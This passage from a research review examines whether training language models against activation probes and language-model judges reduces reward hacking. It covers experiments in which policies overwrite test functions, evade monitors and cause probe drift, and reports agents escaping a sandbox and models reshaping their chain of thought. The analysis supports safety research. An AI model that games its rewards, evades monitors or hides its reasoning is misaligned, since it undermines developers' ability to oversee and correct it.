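Even at 70% accuracy, monitors with random errors did at least as well as these two. This fits the earlier argument that a policy can learn to exploit systematic misses but not random ones.

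A probe trained on the hack itself again worked well. Wong and colleagues trained it on data from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe's penalty, and the model did not learn to hack in any of them. The penalty also suppressed hacking in seven runs that used the training data in a different order. But some of the programming problems in these runs seem to have been used to train the probe too, so the results may overstate how well it works. Developers would also have to discover the hack and collect examples of it before they could use this method, and by then they could close the loophole instead.

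Among the language-model judges that read the code, GLM 5.1 was no more accurate than Qwen3 235B before training, but policies trained against it ended up solving 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3. Wong and colleagues think more capable judges are harder to evade. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 but hurt GLM, so it isn't a reliable way to improve results. All these judges were far larger than the policy, an advantage that a company training its most capable model would not have.

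The evasion also worked on judges that were not used in training. In three runs, the Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three other language models, including GLM, fell by 30% to 34%. This supports the worry that evasion learned through reinforcement could defeat several detectors at once. A second language model would have been a poor held-out detector here, although Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

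The most surprising failure was that four of ten runs learned to hack even when the exact check screened out every hack. A correct solution that also replaced the tests didn't count as a hack, so it stayed in the update and earned 3.5 points. Training thus reinforced replacing tests on problems the policy could solve, and the habit carried over to problems it couldn't. Screening only left the resulting hacks out of the update, whereas a penalty would have discouraged them. The December study's 0.9% was a trace of this effect, but its three runs of 200 steps were too few and too short to show how often runs would learn to hack.

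### Changes in the text and in the activations

Unlike the probes in the hallucination study, this probe read the policy's own activations during training, so its score could fall because the text changed or because the activations did. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues ran the finished text through both the trained policy and the original model:

drift = probe's score on the trained policy − probe's score on the original model

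Negative drift means that training has made the same text look more innocent to the probe.

In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first learned to hack in ways that the probe would have missed from the start. The activations shifted later, once hacking was common. The average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe trained on the hack itself showed no drift on the runs it came from, but a drift of −0.32 on the new runs. Hacking stayed low in those new runs, but the probe had become a less reliable check.

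The scores drifted down even though no gradient passed through the probe, so leaving out the activation term doesn't remove every cause of drift. The drift may have occurred because an update that makes low-scoring text more likely also changes how the model represents similar text.

Screening with the probe produced no drift, even in runs where the policy learned to hack. This suggests that the penalty caused the drift, rather than the hacking itself. The drift was concentrated around layer 22, which the probe read, and nearby layer 18. Layer 9 showed none, and the later layers tested drifted slightly in the opposite direction. A probe on a distant layer might therefore still work as a partial check, although it would miss hacks whose text already looked innocent.

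In one run, the penalty stopped the hacking completely, but the activations still drifted, which damaged the detector. The probe had a very low threshold and initially flagged about 60% of attempts, so lowering the probe score could greatly increase the policy's reward even when the policy wasn't hacking.

### How strong a penalty to use

Wong and colleagues measured how much of the training signal came from the monitor by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. They then varied the penalty's size, the threshold for flagging, and whether the penalty was fixed or proportional to the monitor's score.

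Stronger signals went with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but also with somewhat more drift in the probe (−0.24, which is negative because greater drift is further below zero). When penalties were small and infrequent, hacking increased the net reward even when the monitor caught it, so evasion was unnecessary. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correctness, 40% of runs collapsed and the policy produced only wrong answers. The average penalty in those runs was nearly as large as the reward for a correct solution, so the policy learned more from the probe than from the tests.

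Easier problems reduced hacking at every level of monitoring, which is consistent with the argument that models hack less when they can succeed honestly. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in 60% of runs on the easiest set, compared with 100% on the standard set, and it started about 70 steps later on the easiest set. The researchers extended the runs on the easiest set to 800 steps and saw little change, but they didn't extend the others.

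### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then tested these lessons in two other environments. In the first, Qwen3-4B answers patients' medical questions, some of which suggest a wrong diagnosis. It earns 1 point for agreeing with the doctor's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with the patient's mistake. In the second, the model writes one-paragraph biographies and earns points for factual accuracy, detail and quality. Detail counts double, so the model learns to invent facts.

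The improved designs used a lower threshold, easier training examples and either a more capable judge or, for the probe, screening instead of a penalty. The table shows how much each monitor changed the hacking rate compared with no monitor, in percentage points:

| | Medical chat | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, original design | No reduction | No reduction |
| Probe, improved design | −22.4 | −9 |
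| Language model, original design | Some reduction | No reduction |
| Language model, improved design | −23.2 | −86.2 |

In the medical environment, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. The probe's success is surprising because it was barely better than chance on test data, with an AUC of 0.65. At the threshold the researchers chose, it caught 75% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flagged 48% of the others. If the two kinds were equally common, discarding the flagged answers would reduce the sycophantic share only from 50% to about 32%. The easier questions also contributed to the result.

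On the biographies, the probe caught 68% of hacks in test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Screening and the easier examples made the probe's results slightly worse. The improved language model stopped the hacking, defined as high detail with very low accuracy, but the biographies scored only 0.32 for accuracy, compared with 0.49 for a model trained without the double weight and 0.11 for a model trained with no monitor.

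The claims became more cautious as the work went on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate 2026 version with only the coding and medical environments, reports that the best methods matched training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. The ICML 2026 abstract for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. In the November version, the researchers claim a return to pre-training levels only for "some interventions" and say that no method fully stopped hacking without affecting performance. The language model in the medical environment looks like an exception to that last claim.

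### A shortcut score inside the advantage

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tried to avoid needing examples of hacking by writing 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In one pair, a worker whose employer counts closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence gives a direction d, which they call the shortcut direction.

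Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, were trained on programming problems with the same rewards that Wong and colleagues used, and were allowed to rewrite the test function. Both models went through a *rebound*. For about 10 steps they often rewrote the tests but failed, because their solutions didn't pass even the new ones. They then mostly tried to solve the problems until about step 25, when they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that anything would pass. The pattern appeared in five runs of each model. On easier problems, Llama went back to hacking but Phi never did. Limiting how many correct answers could count in each update made the rebound happen earlier in both models.

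The shortcut score rose as hacking increased and separated hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for formality, verbosity and code style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely than the shortcut score did. Wu and Tang think the models represent hacking mainly as taking a shortcut and less as deception.

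Their method, *Advantage Modification*, puts this score into the calculation of each attempt's advantage. For attempt i with activations h_i, the score is s_i = h_i · d, and its position relative to the group is

z_i = (s_i − group average) / max(group standard deviation, 0.1)

Only attempts with above-average scores lose reward. The additive version subtracts a multiple of z_i, and the multiplicative version scales the reward down:

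additive: r_i′ = r_i − α · max(z_i, 0)

multiplicative: r_i′ = r_i · (1 − α · σ(z_i)) if z_i > 0, and r_i otherwise

Here r_i is the original reward, α sets the strength, and σ converts z_i into a number between 0 and 1. Training then calculates the advantages from the modified rewards in the usual way.

A successful hack earns 3.5 points and an honest failure earns 0.5. If the hack's z_i is 1 and α is 2, the additive version reduces its reward to 1.5 points, still more than an honest failure earns. The multiplicative version reduces it to −1.6. With α at 1, the multiplicative version would reduce it to 0.9, so hacking would still earn more than failing honestly. This probably explains why Phi's hacking rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2.

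| Method | Phi: hacks | Phi: problems solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the shortcut direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
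| Trained without permission to rewrite tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative version also reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1%, and in Qwen3-8B from 75.2% to 16.0%. Both models still hacked far more often than those trained without write access. Because the score is relative to the group, the penalty weakens as hacking spreads. If all the attempts at a problem are hacks, roughly half score below average and are not penalised.

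Wu and Tang write that they read the score at the last token of the prompt, but then the method would have no effect. All attempts in a group share the same prompt, so they would all get the same score and every z_i would be zero. Given the results, they presumably read activations from the answers, as they did when they measured how the score followed hacking, but anyone reproducing the work would need to settle this first.

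Wu and Tang also checked whether reinforcement learning had moved the shortcut direction. They recomputed it from the same sentences in models trained with and without the loophole, and it had hardly changed. But these models were trained without the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether the score still detects hacks in a model trained against it, the case in which Wong and colleagues found drift.

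### Does a probe add anything to reading the output?

The natural baseline for a probe is a judge that reads the same answers. In Wu and Tang's experiment, hacking was 7 to 9 points lower with the shortcut score than with Claude, but they gave Claude only a general instruction to look for exploits. They attribute Claude's weaker result to its acting only while the model writes, but a penalty from Claude enters training just as theirs does. The form of the penalty is a more likely explanation. Switching the shortcut score from an additive to a multiplicative penalty cut Phi's hacking by 40 points, and they didn't try Claude's verdicts in the multiplicative form. The experiment therefore can't show that the activations contained anything Claude had missed.

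Wong and colleagues got mixed results when they compared probes with language models. In December the probe did better than Claude. Claude's instructions described the hack, which was overwriting the test function, but the probe had been trained on labelled examples of it. In November the probe hadn't seen the hack, and neither it nor the language model prevented hacking in the coding environment. The two did about equally well on medical questions, and the language model did far better on biographies. The *HACKTRACE* detector used both activations and the finished files, which suggests that the two sources can complement each other. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) similarly concludes that mitigation can't rely on activations alone for agents that play text games and shop online.

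The clearest negative result comes from a small arithmetic experiment in 2026. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to evaluate sums, with a grader that also accepted the answer you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never found the loophole. The researcher then printed the wrong answer in the prompt, added an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five steps the model was copying the wrong answer every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

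A linear probe detected these hacks with an AUC of 0.998, but simpler checks worked about as well. Comparing the model's answer with the number in the prompt identified all of them, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was 0.565, close to chance, so it couldn't provide an early warning.

The researcher then tried to produce a hack that was harder to detect by requiring the model to show its working without checking whether the working was right. The model did the sums rather than learning to fake the working, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This was one run of a tiny model on a toy task, and a larger model might have produced convincing false working that training would then have reinforced.

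The other experiments share this limit in a milder form. In the two coding environments, a short program can find every replaced test function, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing write access would be simpler than their method. The researchers could count each hack because they knew it in advance. The models had at most 8 billion weights and a few hundred steps of training, and none is known to have produced a hack that left no sign in the output.

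## Developers' practice and the option of holding detectors back

All the policies in these experiments were small. As of December 2026, no company that trains frontier models (the most capable of their time) appears to have disclosed rewarding or penalising a policy for what a detector finds in its activations. This is weak evidence about what companies do, because they publish few details of their training.

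OpenAI discloses that it uses probes to monitor training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a three-layer system that covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Probes check a model's activations for suspicious patterns, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should step in.

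OpenAI tested the system on the record of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. In September, when a model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes. The September result is better evidence, because OpenAI expanded the system after the July incident and so knew what to look for in the July test. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed.

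The probes would become part of training if OpenAI's staff removed flagged attempts from the update. It is unclear from OpenAI's public descriptions whether they do this.

Interpretability has a smaller role in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, partly because monitoring has limits. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI was investigating activation monitoring as one way to rely less on visible reasoning. In early 2026, Nanda judged the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards to be experimental.

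### The rule about written reasoning

The closest documented practice to holding detectors back concerns the chain of thought. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. A model did so in OpenAI's 2025 experiment with a monitor. The guidelines also call for graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Because these graders would not see the reasoning, they would penalise the model only for its actions.

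Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't protect it from training altogether. If c is the reasoning and a is the answer, the log-probability of the whole attempt is

log π(c) + log π(a | c)

and the reward multiplies the gradient of both parts. Reasoning that leads to a successful hack therefore becomes more likely even if no grader reads it. But a candid plan and a concealed one gain equally if they lead to the same answer.

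OpenAI hasn't always kept to this rule. In May 2026 it disclosed that some graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during the training of models it later released. CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, which reposts the announcement, says that OpenAI fixed the affected reward pathways and found no clear evidence of damage to monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The same kind of accident could happen with activations once probes run throughout training, because their flags could end up in a transcript that a grader reads.

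Activations differ from written reasoning in several ways that make training on them look less risky. The policy samples its reasoning token by token, so a reward that depends on the reasoning directly changes the probability of those tokens. Reward has no such direct effect on activations, although Wong and colleagues found that they can drift anyway. A model can also stop writing its reasoning down. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning tokens, only tool calls. But a model can't compute without activations, so the information has to be somewhere inside it, though perhaps in a form that the detector can't read. Developers can't recover a plan that the model never wrote down, but they can fit a new probe when an old one fails.

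The analogy holds better for what developers lose if evasion does occur. They lose the evidence in activations, which is becoming more valuable as written reasoning becomes less reliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two imperfect proxies for the problem: how well a model solves tasks without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

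When OpenAI's researchers told models to alter their reasoning in a specified way, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute also finds, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. If developers can no longer learn much from written reasoning, they will need activations as an independent check, and that check will be less useful if they have already trained models against it.

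Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a way to train on reasoning without penalising what a monitor finds in it. They reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information:

I(C; Y) = E[log p(y | c) − log p(y)]

Here C is the reasoning and Y is the output. Suppose a model tampers half the time, and a reader of its reasoning can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will. The reasoning then provides about 0.53 of the one bit needed for certainty. The objective uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so it doesn't reward the model for looking innocent. Training on it improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. In models without this problem, it helped both reasoning monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. A model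 could still write reasoning that predicts its action while concealing its motive. But the idea of rewarding a model for being easy to read, rather than for looking innocent, might carry over to activations.

### Goodfire's programme and its critics

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* makes the most developed public argument for using interpretability in training. Goodfire compares ordinary training to guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, change the data and try again. Goodfire wants to see what each example would teach the model and choose which lessons to keep.

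Goodfire gives the example of texts that do arithmetic in the style of a pirate. Training on many of them makes a model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into many directions that researchers can label, to estimate how much an update would strengthen each direction. A user could then ask for the arithmetic without the pirate style. In a more ambitious version, a language model with a written set of principles would make this choice for every example.

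Goodfire says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because predicting pirate words still lowers the loss and the model learns to represent them another way. Its principle is "not fighting backprop", which means not working against the changes the gradient pushes the model towards. Preventative steering, which Goodfire names as an inspiration, adds the unwanted trait to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. While the trait is being added, the model can predict the pirate words without learning to produce them itself, so the gradient pushes it much less towards learning the trait.

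In February 2026, critics on AI safety forums objected that the proposal to choose among the components of a gradient doesn't escape the usual argument against training on internals. One compared it to a cleverly designed perpetual motion machine. Another wrote that it would work only if developers could identify and correctly interpret all of the components, because otherwise the training pressure would move into the ones they don't understand.

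The first objection is strong against deleting directions, and Goodfire agrees. It is weaker against a method that removes the reason to learn the trait, because less pressure is left to move elsewhere. How much is left has to be measured. Goodfire's best-documented result, the hallucination study, doesn't measure it, because the study used a probe on a frozen copy of the model as a reward and didn't edit gradients. Goodfire says it has found ways to modify gradients that training hasn't got around so far, but it also calls its solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use in a frontier run.

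Other critics worried about who would buy the technology. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports, despite its headline, that Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. One critic couldn't see where profits on that scale would come from unless Goodfire helped frontier companies train on internals. Nanda doubted that this was Goodfire's main plan and pointed to its scientific customers.

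In November 2026 Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, says that the researchers will have access to internal signals from training. It also cites a report that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire's managers saw more long-term value in selling to several AI developers. The critics were therefore right that frontier companies would become customers. However, the announced work is diagnosis, and no published description of it mentions using readings of a model's internals in a reward.

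Participants in the February debate also disagreed about how hard it would be to add probes to frontier training. Nanda expected it to be "such a massive pain" that companies would do it only for a major gain. A commenter replied that a developer could simply run the model, apply the probe and add its output to the reward. Nanda accepted that this would be less trouble than he had suggested, but said developers would have to read activations while the model was sampling, or run the finished text through the model again. He also thought they would be reluctant to complicate a delicate and expensive system. Another commenter estimated that the changes would take "at most a few days" and didn't think regularly retraining the probe would be hard either.

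Running the probe takes very little compute. A model with 10 billion weights does roughly 10 billion multiplications per token, while a linear probe on 5,000 activations does 5,000. Getting the activations out of software built for speed is harder, but OpenAI's monitoring suggests that the company has largely solved this. Using the probe as a reward would be more demanding than sending an alert within 15 minutes, because every attempt would need a score before the next update. Even so, engineering difficulty no longer looks like a reliable barrier.

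### Training on one detector and checking with another

Goodfire's response to the loss of a test set is to train with some interpretability tools and test with others. Tools used in training must need little compute because they run constantly. A developer needs to test a finished model only once before release, so it can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate the model's internals at length.

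Whether this works depends on how often the two detectors fail on the same cases. Suppose that each misses 10% of tampering. If their errors are independent, the second detector catches 90% of what the first misses. If the second misses 60% of those cases, it catches only 40% of them, even though its overall accuracy is the same. Here are the two possibilities for 1,000 attempts that involve tampering:

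| | Independent errors: second catches | Independent errors: second misses | Shared errors: second catches | Shared errors: second misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First catches (900) | 810 | 90 | 860 | 40 |
| First misses (100) | 90 | 10 | 40 | 60 |

Before training, the two detectors together miss 1% of tampering in one case and 6% in the other. If training against the first detector then eliminates all the tampering it catches, only the tampering in the bottom row remains. The second detector misses 10% of that remainder in the one case and 60% in the other.

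The selection model shows what a second detector adds. With the original values, 60% of runs are aligned, the first detector catches 30% and misses 10%, and f is the share of caught cases that training makes undetectable to it. If m is the share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses, a developer who uses both only as checks faces a risk of

0.1m / (0.6 + 0.1m)

A developer who trains on the first and checks with the second replaces 0.1 with q = 0.1 + 0.3f, and 0.6 with 1 − q:

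| | m = 10% | m = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors used only as checks | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Training on the first, f = 5% | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Training on the first, f = 30% | 2.3% | 12.3% |

The second detector lowers the risk in every row, but the break-even value of f is still 14.3%, because m multiplies the odds of misalignment equally in both arrangements. This assumes that training does not change m. If training at f = 5% also raised m from 10% to 60%, the risk would be 7.2%, well above the 1.6% from using both detectors as checks. Training could plausibly raise m, since Wong and colleagues found that evading one language-model judge also made three others less accurate.

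Detectors can share errors. Two probes on the same layer both fail if that layer doesn't contain the information they need. Two probes trained on the same examples may both miss a kind of tampering that the examples lack. Goodfire notes that the most successful interpretability tools so far rely on a shared assumption about how models represent things, so they could all miss something that a model represented differently. Goodfire is more optimistic about highly expressive tools such as *activation oracles*, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

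Shared labels are particularly dangerous because they can also hide the problem from the people testing for it. Suppose a language model labels 1,000 real cases of tampering and wrongly marks 50 as honest. Both detectors trained on these labels learn to pass those 50, and each independently misses 50 of the other 950. The first detector therefore misses 100 cases, and the second catches only about 47 of them. But a developer who tests with the same labels counts only 50 misses by the first detector, and so believes that the second catches about 95% of the first's misses when it actually catches about 47%.

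Detectors made from language models have a similar problem. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute warned of shared blind spots within a family of models. In one of the institute's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When it also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. Nobody has explained the increase, and the number of records is not public. But the result shows that giving a monitor more evidence doesn't necessarily improve it, especially when the monitored model wrote the evidence.

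Developers can test whether two detectors share errors by running the second only on cases that the first misses. The true labels for these cases must come from neither detector, as with tampering that the developers planted or that a program can confirm. If the second detector catches 90 of 100 such misses, the standard error is 3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 90% catch rate from 40%. Collecting 100 misses requires about 1,000 known cases if the first detector misses 10%.

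This describes the policy before training, and training may produce new kinds of miss. A better test is to train an expendable model against the first detector until the model evades it, then see what the second detector catches. Developers can repeat this with second detectors that each differ from the first in one way, such as the layer, labels or method, to find out which difference keeps the two detectors most independent. The results would still have to carry over to the model they intend to release.

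### Conditions on using internals

Some people would allow training on internals only under certain conditions. One proposal is to do it at the very end of training, with no capabilities training afterwards, so that hidden faults have no further chance to develop. Developers would evaluate the model as it was just before this step, and would trust the final model no more than that earlier version.

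The detector gives untainted evidence about the earlier version. If the last step can only reduce bad behaviour, that evidence also sets an upper limit on bad behaviour in the finished model. This assumption is plausible for a short, narrow step, but training on a detector can do unintended harm, as when Wong and colleagues' penalties made some policies worse at programming.

The rule also limits what developers gain from training on the detector. If the earlier version shows signs of deceiving its developers, they should reject it, and this training can't make it acceptable. If it shows none, the detector provides little training signal. The proposal makes more sense for faults that come in degrees. A developer might accept an earlier version that invents facts in 5% of its answers and still want to lower that rate before release.

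The developer would also have to publish the earlier version and make it as widely available as the new one. Outsiders could then run their own detectors on both and look for differences produced by training on internals. But the developer would be offering the public a model it believes to be worse behaved, and paying to serve two models. The person who proposed this condition also suggested using both versions side by side for high-stakes work, so that misconduct by the earlier one would serve as a warning about the other, but doubted that a company would really shut down both.

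Giving outside evaluators private access would bring much of the benefit. Under the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, receives training checkpoints and records of interventions in training. The claims it will assess include that training did not reward subversion and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, criticises the access for its narrow scope and for excluding internal messages. Such evaluators could compare versions of a model from before and after training, but might not learn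 about a grader that accidentally read a probe's flags.

Another option is to train on internals only for goals unrelated to honesty. Nanda sees little danger in using them to stop a model from filling its code with unnecessary error handling, or to help it adapt to a user's language and culture. If the model evaded such a detector, the fault would still be visible in its output, and the hidden tendency would be harmless. He is more worried about using internals to train against reward hacking, because this might damage the ability to detect deception in general.

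This condition seems the safest, but it gives up the strongest reason for training on internals, which is to influence motives that don't show in outputs. The main remaining benefit is lower cost. Developers would also have to check that the chosen goal is unrelated to honesty inside the model, by measuring the accuracy of held-out honesty detectors before and after training. They would need a comparison run trained without internals, because Wehner and Fritz found that probes can lose accuracy even after training on a text classifier's labels.
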